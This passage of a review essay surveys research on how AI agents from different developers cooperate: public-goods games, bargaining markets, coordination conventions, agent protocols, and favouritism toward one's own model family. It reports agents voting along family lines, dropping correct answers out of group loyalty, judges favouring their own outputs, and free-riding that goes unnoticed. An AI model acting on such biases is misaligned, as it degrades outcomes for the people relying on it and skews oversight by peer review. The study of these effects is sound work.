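The study's title refers mainly to how little the models' contributions varied with the risk. Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen each contributed almost the same amount at every risk level above zero. By contrast, human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Four of the five models, all except GPT, contributed even when the risk was zero and a contribution helped nobody.

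In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which choice had the higher average payoff, and their answers changed correctly with the risk. Their contributions hardly changed, so misunderstanding the game doesn't fully explain their behavior. Extreme caution might explain contributing 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but it can't explain contributing when there is no risk.

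The models adapted somewhat to their partners. Huynh and colleagues seated each model with five scripted players who contributed a fixed amount or copied the group. GPT cut its total to 4.5 units when its partners always contributed 4 units, though the best response was zero. Claude and Gemini mostly stopped contributing once the pool was full. Qwen responded in the wrong direction to partners who contributed nothing, giving about 30 units, 12 of them after the target was out of reach. The models played exactly optimally in 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all 186 the best response was the equal split they usually made anyway.

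### Is a mixed group only as good as its worst member?

In the mixed groups, one model held one to five of the six seats and another model held the rest. The researchers ran 1,500 of these games across risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. The prompts contained the rules and the history of contributions but not the models' names, so the results don't measure any effect of knowing who made a partner. The table gives the percentage of games that reached the target for five of the ten pairs. Each mixed entry covers 30 games, and the columns at either end show groups made up of a single model.

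| Pair (A with B) | B alone | 1 seat for A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with GPT | 78 | 53 | 60 | 73 | 83 | 97 | 100 |
| GPT with Qwen | 0 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 30 | 78 |
| Gemini with Qwen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 37 | 100 |
| Claude with Qwen | 0 | 23 | 70 | 77 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok with Qwen | 0 | 83 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent succeeded in 37% of games, compared with the 83% or so expected if a mixed group performed like the average of its members. Groups of GPT and Qwen agents performed close to Qwen's own level at almost every split and succeeded in 10% of games overall. These pairs suggest that a group performs only as well as its least cooperative member. But groups of Claude and Qwen agents did better than the average of their members at every split, and one Grok agent was enough for a group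 with five Qwen agents to reach the target in 83% of games.

The difference comes from how much Qwen's partners contribute beyond their own share. Five Gemini agents contribute exactly 100 units. One Qwen agent usually adds 18, in nine payments of 2, which leaves the group one payment short of the target. Five Claude agents contribute about 105 units, enough to cover the shortfall. One Grok agent at 35 units and five Qwen agents at 18 each make 125. A mixed group's total is thus close to the sum of what its members contribute separately, but a small difference in that total can decide whether the group reaches the target. Groups of Gemini copies always succeeded, but with no margin for error. Grok copies contributed more than they needed to, and in a mixed group that excess makes up for Qwen's shortfall.

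When an agent contributes matters as much as how much it contributes. Of the 385 mixed games that missed the target, 323 included Qwen. Huynh and colleagues calculate that 298 of those would have succeeded if every Qwen agent had contributed 2 units in the last round instead of nothing. This assumes that the other players would have acted the same way, which is reasonable for a last round in which everyone moves at once. The other players have time to make up the loss if an agent stops contributing halfway through, but not if it stops in the last round.

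Groups with one to three Claude agents and the rest GPT reached the target less often than groups of GPT alone, even though Claude was the more reliable model. The success rate rose from 53% with one Claude agent to 97% with five. Each mix played only 30 games, so chance may explain part of the dip. Claude's slightly larger payments plausibly led GPT to pay less, as it did beside generous scripted players. If GPT cut its payments by more than the extra Claude paid, the group would fall short, and GPT would have been safer not adapting to its partners.

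Reaching the target did not always mean earning more. At a risk of 10%, Qwen's groups almost never reached it, yet their agents averaged 19.5 units each, slightly more than in Claude's successful groups. Both were far below the 36 units available to players who contribute nothing. At a risk of 90%, Qwen agents playing among themselves earned about 2 units each, compared with 19 for Claude and 20 for Gemini.

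Someone who deploys a bad partner may not see the harm it does. Across their shared games, Qwen agents earned slightly more than the Claude, Gemini and GPT agents beside them, because they contributed less. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents gradually switching to whichever model was earning more. In a population of six, enough for a single table, Qwen became the most common model. At a risk of 90%, that population reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30, with tables drawn at random, Gemini took over almost completely when the risk was 50% or 90%. Gemini agents that happened to sit together kept 20 units each, which outweighed Qwen's advantage at other tables.

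An operator that compares its agent only with direct competitors could therefore choose a model that lowers everyone's earnings, including its own, while a comparison across many separate groups would reveal the mistake. This holds only if agents switch readily when earnings differ. When the researchers made switching less sensitive to earnings, Qwen lost its lead in the small population at the two higher risk levels.

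Qwen's behavior depends on the prompt. The instructions hinted twice at an equal split, and when the researchers removed the hints, Qwen's average contribution rose from about 18 units to 35, enough to reach the target. They tested this only in groups made up entirely of Qwen, but in a mixed group, a Qwen that contributed this much would probably make up for other models' low contributions instead of causing the group to fall short. The table shows how the five models behaved under one set of instructions, and their behavior may change under others.

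### Unfamiliar partners

A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference on machine learning was designed to test more generally whether an agent can cooperate with partners it knows nothing about in a situation it has never seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results. The contest used Concordia, software that simulates social situations in plain language, with a game master that decides what happens when an agent tries to do something. The five settings included haggling over a price, agreeing on a pub and organising collective action at work. Entrants could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked their agents on hidden ones.

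Each agent played in two kinds of group. As a "resident", it filled most of the places and had to keep cooperation going even if the few outsiders who joined were uncooperative. As a "visitor", it was in the minority among agents that might be naively generous, stubborn or willing to cooperate only if others did, and it had to recognise and adopt their cooperative customs. Copies of one model that cooperate perfectly among themselves may still fail as visitors. The top five agents then played each other to decide the winner.

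Smith and colleagues found that some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. A Gemini agent would need those skills to talk a Qwen agent into making its last payment, if the two could talk. However, we can't tell from the contest whether some developers' models are better at this, because entrants submitted only scaffolds. This rule was meant to stop anyone from winning by paying for a more powerful model. The agents also date from 2024, and current models may well be better at persuasion.

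### Bargaining between unequal models

In a market, each agent serves a person, and cooperation means finding deals that leave both sides better off. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes how Project Deal, Anthropic's marketplace for its employees, tested what happens when the two sides have agents of different quality. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then wrote the listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

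Opus agents got better prices both as sellers and as buyers. For items that sold in at least two of the versions, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large for a market where the median price was $12. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 through an Opus agent and $38 through a Haiku agent. Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace* quotes Anthropic's observation that people with Haiku agents got worse deals but did not seem to notice.

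Haiku agents also closed fewer deals than Opus agents, which may have left some buyers and sellers both worse off, whereas a price gap only moves money from one to the other. In a later market where employees exchanged books, agents missed good trades for a different reason. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) attributes most of the shortfall to what the agents didn't know about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books the same way as its person 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

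Anthropic reran the book market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. In Project Deal, too, asking an agent to be friendly or to haggle hard made little difference, except that aggressive sellers started from higher prices. Liang and Xu found that changing their prompts affected the split of the profit more than changing the models did. But their prompts changed how much each side lost by waiting, which alters what a good deal is, while an instruction to haggle hard changes only the style. These results are consistent if models respond to facts about their interests and largely ignore advice on tone.

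Both of Anthropic's markets consisted of Claude agents, so they do not show how a Haiku agent would fare against another company's flagship.

### Do the developers' written rules explain the differences?

These experiments cannot establish whether differences in cooperation come from developers' written rules, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec, because none of them compared versions of a model trained with different rules. The pattern of results still offers some clues.

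The best evidence for a company-wide cause is the sharing test, in which all four OpenAI models scored lower than all four models from other developers. But if a rule discouraged sharing in every OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Mini should also have been uncooperative in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, and it wasn't. The low scores could equally come from a training method these four models shared or from a quirk of the game.

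Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost identical results in balanced populations because of Anthropic's training. That training includes Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to evaluate its own answers against written principles. But GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same low rate of aggressive outcomes without Anthropic's principles. All of these models were probably trained on much of the same material about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cooperative strategies are known to do well. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that similar training data could explain the result.

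Later training seems to affect cooperation. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues included two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that people outside Meta had altered to remove its trained refusals. Both cooperated at different rates from the originals, despite coming from the same starting weights. Removing refusals is a crude change with many side effects, so these results are weak evidence of what a particular rule on dealing with other agents would do.

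An operator's instructions have a clearer effect. When Huynh and colleagues added an opening to their prompt saying that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, Claude's average contribution at zero risk fell from about 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4, while Grok still contributed about 37. This suggests that Claude and Gemini contribute by default when they aren't given a goal, rather than following a firm rule to cooperate.

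## Do separate swarms develop conventions that fit together?

Agents that are willing to cooperate still need compatible conventions, such as what to call things and what a signal means. A swarm can develop these without being told to. But the result is partly accidental, so a second swarm may well develop different conventions, even if it runs on the same model. Language models have an advantage over earlier AI agents because they all learned from human writing and default to many of the same choices. Their defaults still differ in some cases, though, and they often fail to allow for those differences.

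### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with a small game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9, but only if both players pull the same one. Nothing distinguishes the nine better levers, so players who choose among them match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one that strangers can both single out, and if they both pull it, they earn 0.9 every time.

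Agents trained in self-play never learn this. A pair that trains together can earn the full point by settling on any of the nine better levers, and which one they settle on depends on chance during training. Another pair, trained separately, will probably settle on a different one.

Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They trained 12 agents in self-play with one method, varying only the random starting point and details of the network. The agents averaged 24 points out of 25 with their training partners, but only 2.5 with each other. One agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood the hint as "play your second card". Agents can therefore develop incompatible conventions even when a single team trains them all with the same method.

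Their remedy, other-play, makes arbitrary conventions fail during training. Self-play looks for strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximise the players' joint score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi. In the lever game, φ can turn a partner's choice of one 1-point lever into any of the nine, so choosing a 1-point lever scores only 1/9 on average. No other lever is equivalent to the 0.9 lever, so φ never swaps it and it still scores 0.9. In Hanabi, other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.5 to 15.3. Adding a training task about which cards are playable raised it to 22.1.

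Hu and colleagues conclude that developers who can't agree on particular strategies should agree on a training method. They prove that other-play is the best such method if both sides use it, but they assume that the players have no meaningful labels to go by, and language models nearly always have them.

### When the obvious choice differs

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a choice that stands out for reasons other than its payoff. For example, two people might be offered a prize if they both name the same number from 1 to 100. If they chose at random, they would match once in a hundred tries on average, but many people say 1, 50 or 100, which makes a match more likely.

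Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the same 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main comparison pooled models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. When just told to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. This advantage shrank when the instruction was to coordinate, and people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions, some of which depended on culture. Models from a single family coordinated better because their answers varied less. More reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the list.

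Recognising that no choice is obvious is harder still. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, but Bob doesn't know what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Without a shared code, Bob is right half the time, so the pair averages zero points if Alice uses the light. Removing the wall guarantees them a net 5 points, so it plays the same role as the 0.9 lever.

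Pairs of models mostly scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for cat, which worked with its own copies. In a game with GPT-5.2, it wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, but used the light anyway. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "on" for dog was the "natural convention", and the pair lost. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it relied on the light even more. It removed the wall 5% of the time, down from about 75%, although it had no consistent code to share with a copy.

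More capable models didn't reliably do better. Alibaba's small Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall, while its far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned more. But the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues also had models from five developers write programs to play both roles in several games. In one, the programs from different models coordinated almost perfectly by matching A with 1 and C with 2. A method that ignores labels, such as other-play, would have led to a safer but lower payoff. But labels can also create a second obvious answer. In a new version of the lever game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the others and another had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the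 arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Either rule works among agents that share it, but a Claude program and a Gemini program would nearly always fail to coordinate. Even alphabetical order depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" but the German "Hund" comes before "Katze".

### How a swarm settles on a name

Swarms can also build conventions through repeated contact. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this by having populations of 24 agents, all running on the same model, play the naming game. Software repeatedly drew two agents at random, and each picked one of the same ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions and wasn't told it belonged to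 a larger group.

Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each agreed on a single letter by about the 15th round, but the older Llama 2 took longer. Some letters won much more often than others, and these letters differed between models.

Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed all of these preferences. Given only the letters Q and M, new Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. A bias appeared once they had some history. Agents that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45%. Small asymmetries like this accumulated until most populations settled on M.

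Chance also affects which convention a swarm settles on. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes GPT-4o populations that reach consensus although no agent starts with a preference, and separate runs of such populations can end differently. Suppose that swarms of one model settle on name k with probability pₖ, and swarms of another model with probability qₖ. Two separate swarms, one of each model, then settle on the same name with probability Σpₖqₖ, which is 10% if there are ten equally likely names. With ten names, two swarms of the same model match with probability Σpₖ², which is at least 10% and higher if the model favours some names. Swarms of different models can match less than 10% of the time if their favourites differ.

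An established convention can also be overturned. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other name and measured how many it took to convert everyone else. The share ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the population had started with. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any such agents. Unlike these scripted agents, the members of an arriving swarm would also adapt.

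### When the agents already have names

Later work has covered models from more developers, but usually one model at a time. *Indirect tipping* (2026), for example, tested models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta and DeepSeek in separate populations. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mixed models in an experiment that resembles a meeting of swarms with established conventions. Each population had equal numbers of agents from three models, and each model's agents started with a memory full of that model's own meaningless label, such as "fmhja". In each interaction, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory of the last 20 labels. The agents had no reward and no instruction to agree.

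In all seven model families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. When only two models from a family took part, the stronger one's label won 81% of the time in the Claude family and 67% in the GPT-5 family. Minegishi and colleagues think this happens because stronger models more consistently repeat the majority label in their memory, while weaker ones more easily switch to another.

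They represent this consistency with a strength w for each model. If the agents use only labels A and B, and x is A's share of what they say, then in their equation A gains ground when w_A·x is greater than w_B·(1 − x). The tipping point is x = w_B/(w_A + w_B). They estimated strengths of 3.44 for the largest model in Google's Gemma 4 family and 2.52 for the smallest. By this equation, the larger model's label would tend to win from any share above 42%. The equation's predictions correlated with the measured changes at r = 0.65, so chance and other influences also matter.

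The only test across developers used three models of similar size, one from Google and two from Alibaba. The models' labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, too close to an even split to show that any model dominated. Minegishi and colleagues didn't pair one developer's strong model with another's weak one. If their explanation is right, the stronger model would probably win in that pairing too.

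Agents that can talk to each other have more ways to agree. In *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how models coin Korean words, communities that mixed four models produced 31 shared names. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of these. The agent that proposed the name had spoken first in only eight sessions, so speaking first doesn't explain the two models' influence. The study counted a name as shared if at least two agents reported it afterwards, which is a much weaker standard than agreement by a whole swarm.

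Agents that can form conventions with their own kind can't always form them with others. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that pairs of people and pairs of AI systems both succeeded, but mixed pairs failed even when prompts told the models to behave more like humans. Two developers' models presumably have more in common with each other than with a person, so this result shows only that pairings between them need to be tested separately.

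### Copying on the wiki

The OpenAI agents that wrote to each other on a German wiki provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Each agent was active for only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so agents could pass habits on to later ones only through the wiki's pages. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) compares posts under 1,201 usernames with what was visible on the wiki when each post was written.

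They found that agents adopted an option roughly in proportion to how often it appeared. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. To describe wording, De Marzo and colleagues use the formula

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where ρ is the share of form A among the examples in view. The two μ terms are the probabilities of writing A or B out of habit, whatever the examples show. Habit mattered little for terms invented on the wiki. An agent that saw only "#4" for the fourth question still wrote "R4" 5% of the time. It mattered more for typography, and an agent that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time.

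When the page an agent was editing favoured one form and recent edits elsewhere favoured another, the agent followed the page 72% of the time. As a result, individual pages became fairly consistent but differed from one another. Even this single developer's swarm therefore didn't develop one set of conventions.

A newcomer from another developer that copied in the same way would pick up the invented terms almost completely and keep more of its own typography. For two swarms that never met, the formula suggests that if each group of agents copied only the group before it, the share of form A would drift towards μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B), which depends only on the model's habits. On average, the two μ terms add up to 0.09 for invented terms and 0.28 for typography, so the effect of an early accident would fade by 9% and 28% per group, respectively. Separate swarms would therefore differ in their invented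 terms mostly because of how each one started, and in their typography mostly because of their models.

Copying would also let a newcomer change the conventions. De Marzo and colleagues warn that whoever writes first, or while the others are quiet, can steer everyone who comes later. A rival developer's agent could do this, deliberately or not, because it requires no access to the other agents' models or prompts.

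All of this assumes that the agents were copying, which the record can't prove. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, examined the wiki's request log as well as its edits. Among newcomers whose first page did not contain a certain kind of marker, 40.2% of those who went on to use one had earlier requested other pages that contained it, compared with 31.7% of those who didn't go on to use one. Lütje first read this as evidence that the habit had spread from page to page, but he withdrew this interpretation because agents with similar tasks may visit the same pages and write alike without copying. The same objection applies to some of De Marzo and colleagues' results, since agents on the same page often had the same task.

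Lütje also found that four naming schemes proposed by agents failed within hours. The scheme that spread was built from four elements of the test's prompt, which every agent already had. Another developer's agents could have followed it if given the same prompt, but copies of OpenAI's model working on an unrelated task would have lacked those elements. It is unclear whether this coordination helped. Across 510 groups of agents, Lütje found no robust link between coordination and recorded progress, though he couldn't check whether their answers were correct.

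### Conventions by agreement

Developers can also agree on conventions before their agents meet. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in April 2025 and then donated it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. IBM merged its own protocol into A2A that August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports support from more than 150 organisations by April 2026 and integration into Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's platforms. The number of supporters doesn't measure how often agents from different developers use A2A with each other.

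A2A standardises how one agent hands a task to another. AlgeriaTech reports that it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. The foundation, whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also oversees Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which standardises how an agent reaches data and tools. Briefly's *Google's Agent2Agent Protocol Enters the Linux Foundation* describes A2A's message format, and daily.dev's *A year of open collaboration* lists related protocols, including AP2 for payments.

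| Matter | What the protocols fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | A common technical format, JSON-RPC over the web | What the agents mean by the words inside |
| Discovery | An "agent card" that lists what an agent can do | Whether it does those things well |
| Identity | Signed cards, since version 1.0 in March 2026 | Whether the agent deserves trust |
| Payment | A companion protocol, AP2 | What price to accept |
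| Conduct | Steps for handing over a task | Norms, and whether the agents' goals are compatible |

A message channel would solve the cat-and-dog game, since Alice could write "cat". It would help the buyers and sellers in Liang and Xu's bargaining games much less, because they could already exchange offers and their interests conflicted.

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers share a short set of written principles for cases where agents can't talk. Their first version tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. Agents with this text in their prompts consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game. The text reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2, but it helped much less when models wrote programs in advance. It also made agents too cautious in games where they could have built a convention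 as they played, and they kept choosing the safe option.

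## Do agents favour agents of their own model family?

In experiments with small open-weight models, agents that can see which model family the others belong to tend to split into blocs by family. The blocs follow the family name in each agent's prompt, even when that name is false. Models may also favour their own kind without any label, but most of the evidence comes from a different task, judging written answers, and researchers disagree about how much of the effect is real.

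### Electing a leader, removing a peer

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put agents from rival developers in the same group. They used small models from five open-weight families: Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Nvidia's Nemotron, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM. Groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families, in equal or unequal numbers. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent it, with a short message, to two agents of its choice.

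In the leader-election game, the group had 20 rounds to give one candidate at least 75% of the votes. In the exclusion game, the agents voted on which of them to remove. Each removal required about two-thirds of the votes, and the group won if it shrank to a set size before time ran out. Agents received no individual rewards in either game, and the instructions gave them no reason to prefer one family.

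The researchers varied only what the agents were told about each other. In unlabelled runs, agents saw only numbered names such as "agent_3". In labelled runs, the prompt gave every agent's true model family. In mislabelled runs, the researchers shuffled the family names so that every agent had a false one. For example, a Qwen model might be told it was a GPT agent. They also repeated the labelled and mislabelled runs with colours such as teal and coral in place of family names. They ran each version 50 times.

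To look for factions, Del Giudice and colleagues drew an agreement graph for each run, which records who followed whom. If one agent messages another in ten rounds and the recipient's next vote matches the sender's in seven, the link between them has a strength of 0.7. The researchers checked whether links were stronger within model families than between them. They also used an algorithm, run without family labels, to find clusters of agents that often followed each other, and scored how well these clusters matched the families. The score is about 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. They counted an experiment as factional only if both measures clearly exceeded chance.

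All 24 labelled or mislabelled experiments met this standard, and none of the 12 unlabelled ones did. The table gives the range of alignment scores across group sizes.

| What agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | Real families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | Real families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
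| Shuffled family names | Real families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours shown | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

### The label, not the model

When an agent's announced family differed from its real one, agents sided with the announced one. Real families still matched the clusters in two of the 12 mislabelled experiments, both with nine agents in families of unequal size. In those groups, shuffling the names necessarily gave all members of one family the same false name, so the real and announced families overlapped.

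The agents mostly accepted their labels. When asked which family they belonged to, models with no label answered correctly only 35% of the time. Models with a false label repeated it in 78% of their answers and gave their true family in 11%. In one election, a Qwen model labelled as GPT switched its vote and told two other agents that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence".

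The messages contained traces of the agents' real families. Each model could predict text from its own family slightly more easily, regardless of the labels, but the agents' votes didn't follow this difference. Company reputations don't explain the blocs either, because blocs also formed when the labels were colours. In the exclusion game, shuffled colours produced even sharper factions than shuffled family names.

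The design may exaggerate the effect in two ways. In the exclusion game, the number of survivors needed to win equalled the size of the smallest family. When twelve agents in four families of three are told that three can survive, they might take this as a hint that one family should outlast the others. In the leader election, the candidates differed in little besides their numbers and labels, so agents had few other reasons to choose one over another. A label then serves as a focal point that directs each family to a different candidate. Neither objection fully applies to a third task, in which the groups answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark and submitted their elected leader's answer. Labels still produced factions in this task, even though agents could judge candidates by their reasoning.

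### What the split costs

The table shows how often groups succeeded with and without true family names.

| Task | Agents | Success without labels (%) | Success with true labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election | 9 | 100 | 96 |
| Leader election | 12 | 99 | 86 |
| Leader election | 25 | 99 | 84 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100 | 89 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83 | 50 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8 | 0 |
| Science questions | 9 | 82 | 75 |
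| Science questions | 12 | 72 | 64 |

Del Giudice and colleagues report that average success fell from 96% to 81%. This matches the mean of the first five rows. The 12-agent exclusion game accounts for much of the fall. Labelled groups also took about 30% more rounds and generated about 55% more tokens, the units of text for which operators usually pay. Leader elections slowed by about 40%, while exclusion games slowed less because many were already close to the time limit.

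One of the science questions shows how a model-family label can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. A Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a different one, because it reasoned that Qwen models are usually reliable. It then heard the same wrong answer from both Qwen agents it had contacted, and adopted it. Seven of the nine agents eventually voted for the same candidate, and the group answered wrongly.

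### Distrust of outsiders

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether labelling peers with the name of a model family changes how often a model adopts their answer. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with answers from seven supposed peers who all chose the same wrong option. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabelled, 16.4% when the peers had the model's own family name, and 6.9% when they were labelled GPT. Compared with unlabelled peers, only the decrease with the GPT label was statistically significant.

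Distrust of outsiders is therefore a clearer effect than trust in one's own family. GPT was the outside family in every trial, so some of the distrust may have been specific to GPT. But arbitrarily dividing the agents into Group Blue and Group Green lowered the figure further, to 4.2%. Distrust helped in these trials only because the majority was always wrong.

Asking the models to reason step by step halved their conformity to unlabelled peers and left no significant difference between families. Reasoning didn't prevent factions from forming in Del Giudice and colleagues' games, where agents often wrote thousands of characters before voting. Reasoning may help more when a model checks a fact than when it chooses a representative.

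The effect of a label also depends on what an agent gives up by favouring its own group. In Chen (2026), *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, the groups had arbitrary names, and each experiment used a single OpenAI or Claude model. Agents with no shared history divided ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. GPT-4.1 mini gave its own side 6.2 points more on average, but only 1.8 more when it could keep points for itself. Agents in the leader election gave up nothing directly by voting for their own family, so that game resembles the version of Chen's experiment in which agents could not keep points, where a label alone has the most effect.

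Seeing favouritism can make up for the weaker label. After ten rounds of watching group members favour each other, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models shifted a further 3.5 to 8 points towards their own group, even when giving was costly. When Chen scripted a history in which the groups treated each other equally, favouritism fell almost to zero. Blocs in a mixed group could therefore sustain themselves once formed, because each vote along family lines gives the others an example to follow.

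Some of the newest models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) instead split the points almost evenly, with or without a history of real play, although Astra responded strongly to a scripted history of favouritism. Del Giudice and colleagues tested no closed models, so factions may be weaker among the developers' current flagships.

### Recognising one's own writing

Agents could also favour their own family without labels, by responding to the style of each other's text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) distinguished self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models or people, from self-recognition, its ability to tell its own outputs apart from theirs. A model can prefer its own text without recognising it, but they found that the better a model was at recognising its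 own text, the more it favoured that text.

Familiarity might be a simpler explanation for why models favour their own writing. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and text with a high probability has low "perplexity". *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that models used as judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text, regardless of who wrote it. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, so a preference for familiar text would look like a preference for its own.

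Later tests suggest that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs with similar perplexity and still found self-preference, clearly on coding tasks and barely on medical ones. It was stronger where the judge recognised the output as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) changed only the stated author of a text. Judges gave their own text an average score of 5.16 when the label said it was theirs and 4.60 when the label named someone else. Familiarity can't explain that gap, because the text was identical. The judges' initial preference for their own selections was no longer significant once the study controlled for quality and each judge's strictness.

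Some measured self-preference has causes other than bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that capable models often favour their own answers because those answers are better, although harmful self-preference remains when the models make mistakes. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known experiments and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to judges' uncertainty about the task.

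Models can favour their own answers even when the answers are anonymous. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how a model ranked its own medical answer with how other models ranked that same answer, so that differences in quality couldn't explain the result. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own.

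Hiding names did little to reduce these judges' preference for their own family, but it eliminated the factions in the voting games. This is probably because a medical answer reflects many choices about content and style that a judge from the same family might also have made, while a short message asking for a vote reveals much less. Operators who use agents to review each other's work therefore can't rely on anonymity alone to prevent this bias.

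Telling a model that its partner is a copy can also change how it acts, as Hayler and colleagues found when GPT-5.2 took more risks with a supposed copy. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated public goods game, another test of how much players contribute to a shared pool. They told the models that they were playing either against themselves or against "another AI agent", and this significantly changed how much the models cooperated. The result doesn't establish loyalty, since a model might also change its play because it expects a copy to choose as it does.

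### A shared taste for machine-written text

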